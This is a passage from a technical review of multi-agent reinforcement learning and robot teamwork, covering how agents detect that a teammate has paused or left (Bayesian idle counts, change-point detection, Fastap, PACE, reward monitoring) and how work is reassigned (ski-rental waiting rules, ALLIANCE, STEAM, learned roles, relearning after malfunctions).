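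Another test by Leibo and colleagues gives clearer evidence that specialised teams are fragile. They filled every place in a team with copies of one trained agent. In a chemistry game, players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent learning, did well together and with unfamiliar agents, but badly with copies of themselves. Some agents had specialised and relied on others to behave in a particular way, so a team of copies lacked some roles even though every place was filled.

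The game Clean Up comes closer to having a teammate leave and return. Seven players collect apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. In two scenarios, four unfamiliar players alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 steps of eating apples. The three trained agents would do best if some of them cleaned while the four were eating, which means repeatedly taking over the cleaning and handing it back. But players earn individual rewards, and the four compete for apples when they aren't cleaning, so they are not absent from a shared task. Across all the game's scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues found that only agents trained to maximise the group's reward did significantly better than random.

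Clean Up's rules also allow true absences. Any player can fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 steps. Agents trained in this game may therefore have some experience of missing players, but the published scores do not separately measure how the remaining players behave during those steps.

### A robot arm that pauses

The most direct test of a teammate pausing and then returning comes from robotics. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to control several robot arms, using recorded demonstrations instead of trial and error. The model generates the next movements of all the arms together, along with predictions of what their cameras will see, so execution is not decentralised.

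In one simulated task, four arms pass a shoe down a line. The model plans 24 control steps ahead, carries out the first eight and then plans again from new observations. After the second arm had released the shoe to the third, the researchers held the second arm still for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds. They compared the full model with an "independent" version, in which each arm has its own camera and a shared overhead view, but its part of the model receives no information from the other arms' parts.

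| | Full model | Independent arms |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 without the pause | 95 | 39 |
| Successes in 100 with the pause | 99 | 44 |
| Median delay before the receiving arm starts | 12 steps | 6 steps |
| Median delay before it grasps the shoe | 9 steps | 1.5 steps |

The pause did not reduce success in either version, but there is no good evidence that it helped. With the pause, the full model succeeded in four more of the 100 starting set-ups, and the independent arms in five more. Both conditions used the same set-ups, so the fairest comparison is how many changed from failure to success or back. Even if none changed for the worse, a two-sided sign test would give p-values of 0.125 for the full model and 0.063 for the independent arms, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

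The pause affected the timing of the two versions differently. With the full model, the receiving arm waited for most of the pause, and its delay was longer than the independent arm's in 86 of 99 comparable episodes. Access to the other arms' states evidently helped it adjust. But the independent arms lost no successes either, so this adjustment cannot explain why the pause was harmless. The large gap between the two versions existed before anyone froze an arm.

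A simpler explanation is that the frozen arm had almost nothing left to do. It had already let go of the shoe, so its teammates only needed to avoid a collision. Freezing the arm before it released the shoe would have been a harder test.

In 18 episodes with the full model, the second arm grasped the shoe again after the researchers gave back control. The team still completed all 18 deliveries, so the success rate doesn't reflect these repeated grasps. In a task with less room for error, a returning member that repeats a finished step could undo its teammates' progress.

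### Why a short pause can hide a problem

Waiting is often the right response to a short absence, and it is what an unprepared team tends to do. In the workshop, a robot that stays at its own station loses 10k over an absence of k blocks, while one that covers both stations and later changes back loses 5k + 20. Staying put is at least as good for absences of up to four blocks. In longer absences, it loses 5k − 20 more than covering both stations, which is 30 for an absence of ten blocks. A robot that has never learned to cover the other station would therefore make the best choice in every test of up to four blocks, and its weakness would show only in longer tests.

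Waiting is safer when an agent can see what its teammate is doing. For example, a receiving arm that sees its teammate blocking the way can hold back until the path is clear. When an agent gets no sign that its teammate is absent, as in the two-button task, it may carry on as if the teammate were still doing its part.

The shoe relay and the two-button task differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. In the shoe relay, the arm finished its work, paused briefly in view of the others, and then resumed. In the two-button task, the frozen agent was out of sight, still had its whole job to do, and never returned. The teams also learned by different methods. Separating the effects would require an experiment that varies one of these conditions at a time in the same team.

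| Test | What stops | For how long | Can the others see it? | Does it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons (Zhao and colleagues) | One of two agents | Whole episode | No | No |
| Cooking (Agapiou and colleagues) | One cook | Whole episode | Yes, when in view | No |
| Clean Up (Agapiou and colleagues) | Four of seven players stop cleaning | 200 steps at a time | Yes, when in view | Yes |
| Shoe relay (Fan and colleagues) | One of four arms | 16 steps | Yes | Yes |

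None of these tests takes a team that has mastered a shared task by reinforcement learning, removes a member long enough for a takeover to be worthwhile, and then returns that member. None includes a silent absence that ends, so they cannot show whether agents notice a return as well as a departure. Saleh Abadi and Soh's wildfire agents leave to recharge and come back, but that experiment mainly concerns how agents learn from shared rewards. The tests also didn't stop the same teammate for different lengths of time, which would show how long an absence must last before an ordinary team's habit of carrying on starts to reduce its reward.

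## How can an agent tell that a teammate has stopped, and adjust in time?

An agent does not need to infer a teammate's absence if it is told which teammates are present. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), for example, simulated figures carry a table together, and each one receives an up-to-date list of its teammates at every control step. When one of five carriers lets go and walks away, it disappears from the list and the other four redistribute their grips. An agent without this information has to infer the absence from its teammate's behaviour, the team reward and any messages, which can mislead it because working teammates also pause.

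### Counting idle steps

Suppose one workshop robot starts out believing that there is a 5% chance that its teammate is absent. A working teammate makes no visible progress in 40% of steps, perhaps because it is carrying a part, and an absent one never makes any. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of absence after n idle steps in a row:

P(absent) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4ⁿ)

The probability that the teammate is absent is about 45% after three idle steps, 67% after four and 84% after five. The odds of absence start at 1 to 19, and each idle step multiplies them by 1/0.4, or 2.5.

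If the robot raises an alarm after k idle steps in a row, a working teammate will sometimes set it off by chance. The average time before this happens is (1 − 0.4ᵏ) / (0.6 × 0.4ᵏ) steps:

| Idle steps before the alarm | Probability of absence | Average steps of normal work before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 24 |
| 4 | 67% | 63 |
| 5 | 84% | 161 |
| 8 | 99% | 2,540 |

Waiting for eight idle steps instead of five makes false alarms about sixteen times rarer, but eight steps is 40% of a 20-step absence, which leaves less time for a takeover. How sure the robot should be before taking over depends on how bad a mistaken takeover would be, which the next section covers.

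The calculation assumes that idle steps are independent, but real ones tend to come in runs. A robot that walks ten steps to fetch a part is idle for all ten, so the ten steps are barely more informative than one. A better model would account for what the teammate was last doing and how long that normally takes.

### When a belief gets stuck

In research on ad hoc teamwork, an agent often has a list of possible teammate types, each with a rule that predicts the teammate's actions, and updates the probability of each type as it watches the teammate. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested PLASTIC, a system of this kind, with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), such methods typically assume that a teammate's type never changes.

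That assumption fails for a teammate that leaves and comes back. Suppose the robot has correctly recognised one absence, and its teammate then returns and finishes an item. An absent teammate never makes visible progress, so finishing the item reduces the probability of "absent" to zero. Every later update multiplies that probability by some factor, so it stays at zero and the robot can never recognise a second absence.

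Allowing for sensor errors does not help much, because the robot still takes longer to notice an absence if the teammate has worked reliably for a long time. Suppose the robot's sensors wrongly register progress by an absent teammate in one step out of 1,000. Each step with visible progress then divides the estimated odds of absence by 600, which takes about seven idle steps to reverse. After 100 steps of normal work, 60 of them with visible progress, the robot would need about 380 idle steps in a row to return to its original 5% estimate of absence.

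The remedy is to allow for a small probability that the teammate switches at each step. If p is the current probability of absence, ℓ the chance that a working teammate leaves and r the chance that an absent one returns, the robot first computes

p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)ℓ

and then applies Bayes' theorem to p′ using the latest observation. With ℓ = 1% and r = 5%, the probability of absence develops as follows:

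| Idle steps in a row | Fixed type, starting from 5% | Fixed type, after a visible act | Switching type, after a visible act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 0% | 19% |
| 5 | 84% | 0% | 58% |
| 7 | 97% | 0% | 86% |

The switching model takes about two steps longer than a fresh start from 5%, because the visible act has just shown that the teammate was working. But it detects the tenth absence as quickly as the first.

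In this example, a return is easier to recognise than a departure, because a single visible act shows that the teammate is back, and a teammate that has resumed work produces one within 1.7 steps on average. However, the robot has to be watching, and during a takeover it may be busy at the other end of the workshop. Once the robot serves both stations, a finished item at the second station may also be its own work, so it no longer proves that the teammate has returned.

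Some recent methods still assume that a partner's type is fixed. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies a new partner after a 20-step probing phase, and the agent then uses the response that suits that type. The experimenters draw one type per episode, so the tests do not cover a partner that stops at step 30. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) calculates how to correct a policy when another agent's behaviour shifts. But it assumes that the old and new behaviour are known or can be identified, so a separate method has to detect the change first.

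### Teammates who change their goals

An early method for changing teammates was RAPID, which Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, tested in a game called Cops and Robbers. Two cops must reach the same robber at the same time, so the agent has to work out which robber its teammate is chasing. After each move, the agent multiplies the probability of every goal that failed to predict the move by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and rescales the total to 1. It then mixes in some of its starting belief:

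new belief = β × starting belief + (1 − β) × updated belief

A switching model assumes that, at each step, the teammate has probability β of picking a new goal, drawn from the agent's starting belief. No goal's probability can therefore fall below β times its starting value, so the agent never permanently rules out a goal.

Sarratt and Jhala compared RAPID with an ordinary Bayesian update in five mazes, using one teammate that changed its target once and another that changed it at random. RAPID identified the new target significantly faster in six of the ten combinations of maze and teammate. In the first maze, for example, RAPID needed to observe 1 move on average after a single change, while the ordinary update needed 5. In the second maze RAPID needed 23 and the ordinary update 18, though that difference could be chance. When the comparison also included games in which the teammate never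 changed its target, RAPID's team finished significantly faster in nine of fifteen cases.

The method's speed made it sensitive to noise. Sarratt and Jhala set β to 0.85, which in their formula gives the starting belief 85% of the weight at every step. With two possible targets, one unexpected move would be enough to change the agent's best guess, and their simulated teammates moved with 10% noise. The researchers acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest tuning β. An agent detecting absences would need a much smaller β, or it would treat nearly every pause as a departure.

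Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, used change-point detection instead, which looks for the moment when a series of observations starts to follow a new pattern. In their version of the pursuit game, two predators must catch the same one of six stationary prey. The method has four steps:

1. At each time step, the agent calculates how likely the teammate's latest move would be if it were pursuing each prey.
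2. It arranges these likelihoods as an image, with one row per prey and one column per time step. While the teammate pursues one prey, that prey's row tends to be brightest. When the target changes, the bright line jumps to another row.
3. An image-recognition network looks for such a jump at the middle of a sliding window, and estimates the targets before and after it.
4. If the network finds a jump, the agent discards all evidence from before it and identifies the new target from what followed.

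The network classified 88% of cases correctly with a 20-step window, but only 22% with a 10-step window. Teams that used windows of 10 or 14 steps took longer to catch the prey than a team whose agent ignored the possibility of change, because a false or misplaced change point makes the agent throw away useful evidence. The 20-step window helped when the target changed and did no measurable harm when the target stayed the same.

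But the most accurate detector detects a change ten steps late, because the change has to reach the middle of the network's window first. If an absence lasts less than ten steps, the teammate is already back by then, and the window contains both the departure and the return. Ravula and colleagues didn't train the network on such windows, only on those with at most one change.

The experiments did not include a teammate that stops, but the method could treat "absent" as a seventh type. Absence might even be easier to recognise than a change of prey. By the paper's formula, a teammate with five moves available stands still about 10% of the time, so each still step would multiply the odds of absence by nearly ten. Starting from 5%, two still steps would raise the probability to about 83%. But a predator also stands still once it has seized its prey, which is exactly what the team needs it to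 do.

### Swapping teammates in mid-episode

RAPID and the detector by Ravula and colleagues both need a list of goals or types in advance. Fastap, a method introduced by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, builds its own categories from experience. Its formal model divides the team into agents that the method controls and teammates that it doesn't. After a random waiting time, a new set of uncontrolled teammates, possibly larger or smaller, replaces the old one.

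Fastap first generates many groups of teammates by reinforcement learning and sorts them by behaviour. A network summarises each group's recorded play as a vector of 16 numbers, and a second network has to predict the group's actions from that summary. Fastap then uses a rule called the Chinese restaurant process to decide whether the k-th group belongs to an existing cluster or needs a new one. Before it looks at the group's behaviour, the probabilities are:

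- existing cluster m: n⁽ᵐ⁾ / (k − 1 + α)
- new cluster: α / (k − 1 + α)

Here n⁽ᵐ⁾ is the number of groups already in cluster m, and α controls how readily new clusters form. For example, if α is 1 and two clusters contain four and three groups, an eighth group has a prior probability of 4/8 of joining the first, 3/8 of joining the second and 1/8 of starting a new one. Fastap multiplies each prior by how well that cluster's summary predicts the new group's actions, and chooses the option with the highest product.

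The controlled agents then learn to recognise the clusters:

1. At the start of each training episode, Fastap picks a group of teammates from one cluster and keeps it until the end.
2. A global encoder, which sees the whole state and everyone's actions, produces a short description of the teammates, called the context. Training rewards contexts that settle quickly, stay steady through the episode and differ clearly between clusters.
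3. Each agent has a local encoder that sees only the agent's own observations and actions. It learns to match the global context and to reconstruct what the teammates saw and did.
4. During execution, each agent chooses its actions from its own history and its local context.

The paper says that swaps happen only in evaluation, and its pseudocode agrees, but it also calls one swap interval the "training" distribution. If swaps do happen only in evaluation, the agents practise identifying a group from the start of an episode but never practise noticing that the group has changed.

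Fastap still handled swaps much better than ordinary training. In a foraging game on a 6 × 6 grid, two controlled agents and one or two outside teammates had 25 steps to collect food. Each agent could see only the squares next to it. The researchers replaced the outside teammates every five to eight steps, and scored each team by the share of the food's total value that it collected:

| Method | Steady teammates | Swaps every 5–8 steps | Loss |
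|---|---|---|---|
| Fastap | 0.642 | 0.562 | 12% |
| Fastap without clustering | 0.594 | 0.400 | 33% |
| ODITS | 0.637 | 0.352 | 45% |
| QMIX | 0.569 | 0.306 | 46% |

ODITS, an earlier method for unfamiliar teammates, performed almost as well as Fastap with steady partners but lost nearly half its score when partners changed. Clustering also seems to matter, because without it similar groups count as different types. The researchers found that the context then became unstable even when behaviour hardly changed.

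Very short intervals between swaps were difficult for every method. With a swap every three steps, Fastap scored 0.384 and QMIX 0.222, but results varied so widely between runs that the difference is uncertain. An agent needs a few observations to form a new context, and by then the teammates have changed again.

These swaps sometimes change the number of teammates, so some of them are departures. In one illustrated episode, a teammate leaves just as it and two controlled agents are about to collect an apple. The controlled agents move down the grid and collect food with the remaining teammate instead. The formal model would also allow the departed teammate to return in a later swap. But the scores don't separate departures from ordinary replacements, so they don't measure how well Fastap handles absences in particular.

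### Going to look

Fastap's local encoder works with whatever the agent happens to see. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PACE, which also teaches the agent to look for evidence. In the paper's version of Overcooked, the trained agent prepares dishes on one side of a counter and its partner delivers them on the other. Each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes of its favourite recipe. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so the agent sometimes has to walk around it to see what its partner is doing.

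Walking around the wall earns no reward by itself, so ordinary training leads agents to stop doing it. PACE therefore adds a bonus during training. A separate network predicts the partner's identity from the agent's record of play, and the bonus equals the probability it assigns to the correct identity. The bonus gradually falls to zero. Without the bonus, the success rate with steady partners dropped from 0.553 to 0.173.

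Ma and colleagues then tested a sudden change. The agent played five episodes with one partner and five with another, without being told when the partner changed. PACE needs a special rule for this, because its encoder averages the record over all episodes. In the first episode with the new partner, five sixths of the record still describes the old one. The agent therefore clears its record whenever the result of an episode falls below

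0.8 × best result so far + 0.2 × worst result so far.

If the best result is 10 and the worst is 0, for example, any result below 8 makes it start again.

| Method | Steady partner | Partner changes after five episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.553 | 0.435 |
| Generalist | 0.111 | 0.120 |
| LIAMX | 0.099 | 0.116 |

The change lowered PACE's success rate by about a fifth, from 0.553 to 0.435. The two baselines did no worse after the change, but they could barely cook even with a steady partner. PACE's large lead over them is therefore evidence that it can learn about partners in general, and the drop in its own success rate is the better measure of how it copes with change.

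The rule responds too late to help when a partner is absent within an episode, because the agent checks the result only when the episode ends. The experiment also includes no period when the partner does nothing, since the new partner is working from the start of the sixth episode.

An idle partner is hard to interpret. In the kitchen, partners paired with a baseline that rarely made their preferred dish stood still most of the time because they had nothing to deliver. An agent that counted idle steps would wrongly conclude that they had left. Before treating inactivity as absence, an agent should check whether its teammate had anything useful to do. It could test this by offering a different ingredient and watching whether the teammate takes it.

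### Watching the reward

An agent can also monitor the team reward, which requires no list of types and no view of its teammates. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) uses a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) to do this. In the task, a speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through training, after 20,000 episodes of 25 steps each, the researchers changed either the rule for earning reward or the colours of the landmarks, but both agents kept working throughout.

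PPR processes the total reward of each episode in three stages:

1. It averages the totals of the last eight episodes, giving R̄ₑ for episode e.
2. It measures how sharply this average is moving, with Vₑ = ⅔(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + ⅓Vₑ₋₁.
3. It compares the ten latest values of V with earlier ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds √(−ln 0.0002 / 10), or 0.92. The largest possible gap is 1, so the recent and earlier values must hardly overlap.

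The researchers also tried leaving out the second stage, and then both of the first two. These are averages over three training runs:

| Detector | Change | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Reward rule | 251 | 11 |
| PPR | Colours | 262 | 8 |
| Average reward only | Reward rule | 104 | 298 |
| Average reward only | Colours | 52 | 300 |

The test raised almost no false alarms on the raw reward totals, but it missed the change in two of the three runs in each scenario.

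The simpler detector's alarms give the agent almost no information, even though they came sooner after the reward rule changed. Before the change, it raised about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, and it continued at nearly the same rate afterwards. At that rate, its measured delays of 52 and 104 episodes are roughly what chance would produce. One likely cause of the false alarms is that neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, so a few lucky or unlucky episodes can shift ten values in a row. PPR raised a false alarm only about once in 1,900 episodes before the change, so an alarm within 251 episodes is much better evidence of a change, although its delay varied greatly between runs.

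PPR is useful for noticing a lasting change during training, such as a teammate that has permanently broken down. Its delay averages 251 episodes, or almost 6,300 steps, so it is useless for an absence within an episode, which can last at most 25 steps. Even a faster version would have to wait for the episode to end to get a new total reward. Reward at each step would arrive sooner, but it is noisier, and an agent could not tell from a drop which teammate had stopped, or whether any had.

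### Learning to adapt from context

Large sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, might learn to notice that a teammate has stopped and adjust without a separate detector. In in-context reinforcement learning, the model receives a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, and is supposed to adapt from it without further training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2.

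The study compared two main methods. Algorithm Distillation learns from other agents' complete training histories so that it can imitate how they improved. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from whatever record it receives. The training data covered 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules.

Neither method adapted much. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged 7.4, the same as random actions. Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. Longer records, larger models and information about the partner's actions made little consistent difference.

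Partners never changed in these tests, so the results don't directly measure whether a model notices an absence. Still, a model that fails to adjust to a steady partner over 100 episodes seems unlikely to adjust within a few steps when that partner stops. Recognising that a teammate is doing nothing may be easier than working out its strategy, but the model would still have to adjust its own behaviour.

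The scores also don't show how much each teammate contributed. With the most self-sufficient partners, agents taking random actions scored about 40 in several kitchens, as much as the trained models did. These partners evidently made the soup with little or no help. If one of them left, the score could collapse even for a trained model that had looked like a successful teammate.

### Do messages help?

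The simplest solution would be for a teammate to announce that it is leaving. Pina and De Silva (2025), in *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction*, tested learned messages rather than such announcements. In their tree-cutting game, four agents have 100 steps to cut 12 trees, and each tree needs between one and four agents at once. Each agent turns its current observation into ten numbers and sends them to the others. After 500,000 steps of training, one agent starts to act at random. It recovers at 800,000 steps in one version of the experiment and never recovers in the other.

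The faulty agent keeps moving and may still help cut a tree by accident, so it is not strictly absent. The malfunction lasts for at least 3,000 episodes while the other agents continue to learn. The experiment therefore tests how training recovers from a long disturbance, but not whether agents notice within an episode that a teammate has stopped.

Rewards fell sharply when one agent began to malfunction, whether or not the team exchanged messages. Teams that exchanged messages did slightly better during the malfunction and recovered faster when it ended. If the agent never recovered, the teams' rewards did not recover either. Pina and De Silva conclude that their form of communication does not let agents identify the faulty teammate, and suggest that the faulty agent's messages probably confuse the others.

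Confusing messages are probably not the main reason for the loss, since teams without messages did slightly worse. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because trees that need four agents are hard to cut when one moves at random. Even when the researchers scrambled every message, the team recovered once the faulty agent did, which suggests that the agents had relied mostly on their own observations.

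A more basic problem is that each message describes what the sender sees. The faulty agent's sensors and message network still work, so it keeps sending accurate descriptions of its surroundings while acting at random, and its messages contain no direct sign that anything is wrong. To reveal an absence, messages would have to include information about what the sender is doing.

Even a regular "still working" signal would help a great deal. Suppose a working teammate's signal fails to arrive in 1% of steps and an absent teammate sends none. One missing signal multiplies the odds of absence by 100, which raises the probability from 5% to 84%, as much as five idle steps would. A second raises it to 99.8% if signals fail independently. But real radio links often fail for several steps at a time, so several missing signals in a row may only mean that the teammate is out of range. The signal must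 also depend on actual work, because a robot whose motor has failed can keep transmitting.

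## Who takes over the absent teammate's work, and who gives it back?

An agent that has noticed a teammate's absence can wait, take over the teammate's role, call the teammate back or change the goal. The best choice depends on how long the absence will last, whether anyone else can do the missing work, and why the teammate stopped.

| Response | Best when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The absence is short, or changing over is slow | A robot arm holds back until its neighbour moves again |
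| Take over | The absence is long and another agent can do the work | One workshop robot covers both stations |
| Call back | The teammate could return but doesn't know that the team needs it | A robot is topping up a battery that is nearly full |
| Change the goal | Nobody else can do the work and the teammate won't be back soon | 19 firefighters leave a fire that needs 20 for one that needs 10 |

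In the workshop with two stations, a successful call would be the most valuable response because it would restore the full 10 per block, while a takeover restores only half. But a robot with a failed motor can't answer a call, so the choice is often between waiting and taking over.

### How long to wait

In the workshop, waiting forgoes 5 per block, while taking over loses 10 once. A robot that knew the absence would last k blocks would lose only the smaller of 5k and 10. A robot that doesn't know can wait for two blocks and then take over:

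| Length of absence | Loss if the robot knows the length | Loss if it waits two blocks, then takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 5 | 5 |
| 2 blocks | 10 | 10 |
| 3 blocks | 10 | 20 |
| 10 blocks | 10 | 20 |

The second robot follows the ski-rental rule, so it never loses more than twice as much as the first. The rule is named for a skier who doesn't know how often they will ski, so they rent skis until the total rent equals the price of a pair, then buy.

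If an absence can end at any moment, no other fixed waiting time gives a better guarantee. For example, a robot that took over after one block would lose 15 if the absence ended just afterwards, three times the 5 it would have lost by waiting. If absences always last whole blocks, however, waiting one block is safer. The robot then takes over only in absences of at least two blocks, so it loses 15, which is 1.5 times the best possible loss of 10.

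The guarantee assumes that the robot notices the absence at once, knows both losses and can do the other job. It also excludes any loss from changing back. If changing back loses another 10, a takeover loses 20 in total and the robot should wait four blocks before taking over. Time spent confirming the absence counts towards the wait.

Knowing how long absences usually last allows a better choice. Suppose every absence lasts either one block or ten. These are the average losses, again without changing back:

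| Wait before taking over | 80% last one block | 20% last one block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One block | 7 | 13 |
| Two blocks | 8 | 17 |
| Robot never takes over | 14 | 41 |
| Robot knows each length | 6 | 9 |

The robot should wait one block if most absences are short, because any absence that lasts longer than one block is certain to be long. If most absences are long, it should take over immediately.

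If the teammate is equally likely to return at every step and absences average L blocks, the robot should always expect the absence to last another L blocks, however long it has waited. It should therefore take over at once if L is more than two, and never if L is less. In the detection example, the teammate has a 5% chance of returning at each step, so absences average 20 steps, or two blocks, and taking over at once is exactly as good as never taking over.

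A robot that is unsure whether its teammate has left must also consider the loss from a mistaken takeover. Suppose that changing over and changing back lose 20 together, whether or not the teammate was really absent. The takeover gains 5 per block only if it was. If P is the probability of absence and the absence would last another k blocks, taking over pays on average when

P × 5k > 20, or P > 4/k.

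For an absence with ten blocks to go, the threshold is 40%, and three idle steps are enough to reach it in the earlier example. With five blocks to go, the threshold is 80%, which takes five idle steps. In practice, the robot should watch slightly longer, since another idle step loses only 0.5 and makes the evidence much stronger.

### Impatience and acquiescence

In a larger team, the remaining agents also have to settle which of them takes over. If n identical agents notice the absence at the same moment and can't communicate, the best they can do is for each to step in with probability 1/n. The chance that exactly one steps in is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 50% for two agents and 42% for four. Otherwise, nobody takes over or more than one agent does.

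Parker (1998), in *ALLIANCE*, avoided this problem by giving robots different levels of motivation and having them broadcast what they are doing. Each robot keeps a separate motivation for every task it can do, starting at zero:

new motivation = (old motivation + impatience) × four switches

Each switch is normally 1. A switch changes to 0, and resets the motivation, in any of these cases:

- the robot's sensors indicate that the task no longer needs doing
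- the robot is busy with another task
- the robot has just heard, for the first time, that a particular teammate has started the task
- the robot has decided to give the task up

A robot's motivation to do a task grows at each step by an amount called impatience, which is low while a teammate reports working on the task and high when nobody does. When the motivation passes a threshold, the robot starts the task and announces it.

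A teammate can keep broadcasting without making progress, so the low rate applies only for a limited time. In an extended version of the system, robots learn this limit from experience. Each robot sets it to its own recent average time for the task plus one standard deviation. A robot that averages 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 gives a teammate 70 seconds. Unlike the ski-rental rule, this limit depends on how long the work takes, not on how long absences last or how much is lost in a changeover.

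Acquiescence, the opposite tendency, makes a robot give up a task if it has worked on it for longer than a set time and a teammate has started the same task. After a second time limit, the robot gives up even if no teammate has replaced it. This matters when a robot can't detect its own failure. In Parker's example, a robot unloading a truck has a dirty camera and can no longer find the boxes. Its teammate becomes impatient and takes over the unloading, and the first robot then gives up the task.

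Parker tested the system with three small robots that had to find two simulated waste spills, move both and report progress at regular intervals. In one run, the experimenters removed a robot that was moving the right-hand spill. The robot that had been making the reports became impatient and took over the spill, so both remaining robots had to interrupt their work to report. A takeover can therefore leave another role empty, so a good choice of replacement depends on what that agent will stop doing.

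### An obligation to tell the others

ALLIANCE robots report what they are doing, but they have no shared commitment to the task. Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, from the early 1990s, defines such a commitment. Team members have a joint goal if they all believe it is not yet achieved, all want to achieve it, and know this about each other. A member that privately concludes the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant may stop working towards it only after trying to let the others know.

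Tambe (1997) turned this theory into a working system called STEAM. One of the failures that motivated it involved a simulated helicopter company that sent a scout ahead and waited for its report. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely. The obligation to tell the others would not have helped, because a crashed scout can't send a message.

STEAM therefore also describes how the team's plan depends on its roles. A plan may need every role, need only one of several, or contain a role that depends on another. When the team learns that a member can no longer do its part, the team can work out whether the plan is still possible. If a critical role is empty, the team looks for a member that can fill it and isn't already doing an equally critical job.

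A planned break fits the theory less well. A robot that leaves to charge still has the joint goal, so the basic definition doesn't require it to announce anything. A designer would have to add a rule that a member also reports that it is pausing and, if possible, when it expects to return. With an expected return time, its teammates wouldn't have to guess whether to wait or take over its work.

### Learned roles

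Parker and Tambe wrote the rules for reassigning work by hand. Later methods let agents learn roles through reinforcement learning, and they differ in what can make a role change:

| Method | What determines an agent's role | When it could respond to an absence |
|---|---|---|
| ROMA (2020) | The agent's current observation | As soon as the observation changes |
| RODE (2021) | The agent's history, reviewed every few steps | At the next review |
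| Coach and players (2021) | Instructions from a coach that sees the whole team | At the next instruction |

ROMA's agents could respond quickly to a visible absence, but a silent one may not change their current observation. RODE's agents could use their history to notice a silent absence. The coach has the best view, but the team must be able to communicate with it during the task. In all three cases a learned network sets the roles, so a team that trained with every member present may still fail to reassign them when one leaves.

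Training can also affect how firmly agents keep to one role. In *Inner Attention Supported Adaptive Cooperation for Heterogeneous Multi Robots Teaming*, Huang and Liu (2020) simulated four rescue robots. Two carried supplies (food and water), one carried medicine, and one gave directions to safety. A badly injured victim needed supplies and medicine, while a healthier one needed supplies and directions, so either supply robot could help either victim.

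The researchers compared two critics. One gave equal weight to information about every other robot, and the other used attention, a mechanism that learns which robots matter most at a given moment. With equal weights, each supply robot settled on one kind of victim and did about 90% of the work for that kind. With attention, the two robots shared both jobs almost equally, and the share of choices that the researchers judged unreasonable, such as sending the more distant robot when a closer one was free, fell from 35–50% to 10–15%.

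These figures come from teams with all four robots working, so they do not measure takeovers. But a robot that regularly does both jobs has at least practised the one it may need to take over. The attention mechanism is part of the critic, which the robots use only in training, so this flexibility must be in the policies.

### Relearning after a malfunction

If a team has no suitable response when a member stops, it can resume training. Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh (2024) tested this in *Collaborative Adaptation for Recovery from Unforeseen Malfunctions*, using a grid world where four agents had to collect scattered resources. An agent earned 10 points for collecting a resource and usually lost 1 point per step for each resource left. Agents could push a neighbour that was standing still. After 5,000 episodes, the researchers permanently immobilised one agent and let the team continue learning.

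Their method changes how much each agent's reward counts:

team reward = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ,

where rⱼ is the reward of agent j and wᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of that reward to agent i. After the malfunction, the researchers changed the weights so that every agent gave priority to the immobile one. They added this to VDN, a method that sums the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, and also tested ordinary VDN and agents that learned independently. These are the four agents' combined rewards, averaged over ten runs:

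| Method | Before the malfunction | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 24.0 | −1.0 |
| VDN | 22.2 | −240.0 |
| VDN with relationship weights | 22.2 | 37.0 |

With the new weights, two agents learned to push their immobile teammate one square each, which brought it to the nearest resource so that it could do its own job. With ordinary VDN, the agents learned to push it to a resource in 40% of runs. In the rest, they got stuck pushing each other or collected resources without helping it. The best team's reward was higher than before the malfunction. Losing an agent can't explain that by itself, so comparing the methods is more informative than comparing rewards before and after the malfunction.

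In a second test, four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. When one leg stopped working, the researchers set the other agents' weights for that leg to zero, the opposite of their choice in the grid world. After the agents relearned, the ant travelled almost as far as before, 12.8 compared with 13.2. With the MADDPG algorithm, the distance fell from 13.8 to 11.4.

In both tests, people supplied much of the solution. Findik and colleagues assumed that a detector had already identified the faulty agent and the time of the failure, and they chose the new weights themselves. To do this unaided, a system would have to work out whether to help its teammate or ignore it.

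Relearning is also far too slow for most temporary absences. The ant trained for another 30,000 episodes after the malfunction. The new policy might also work badly once the absent teammate returns. The team could switch back if it saved the old policy before relearning, but neither test included a recovery.

### Finding out what a teammate can still do

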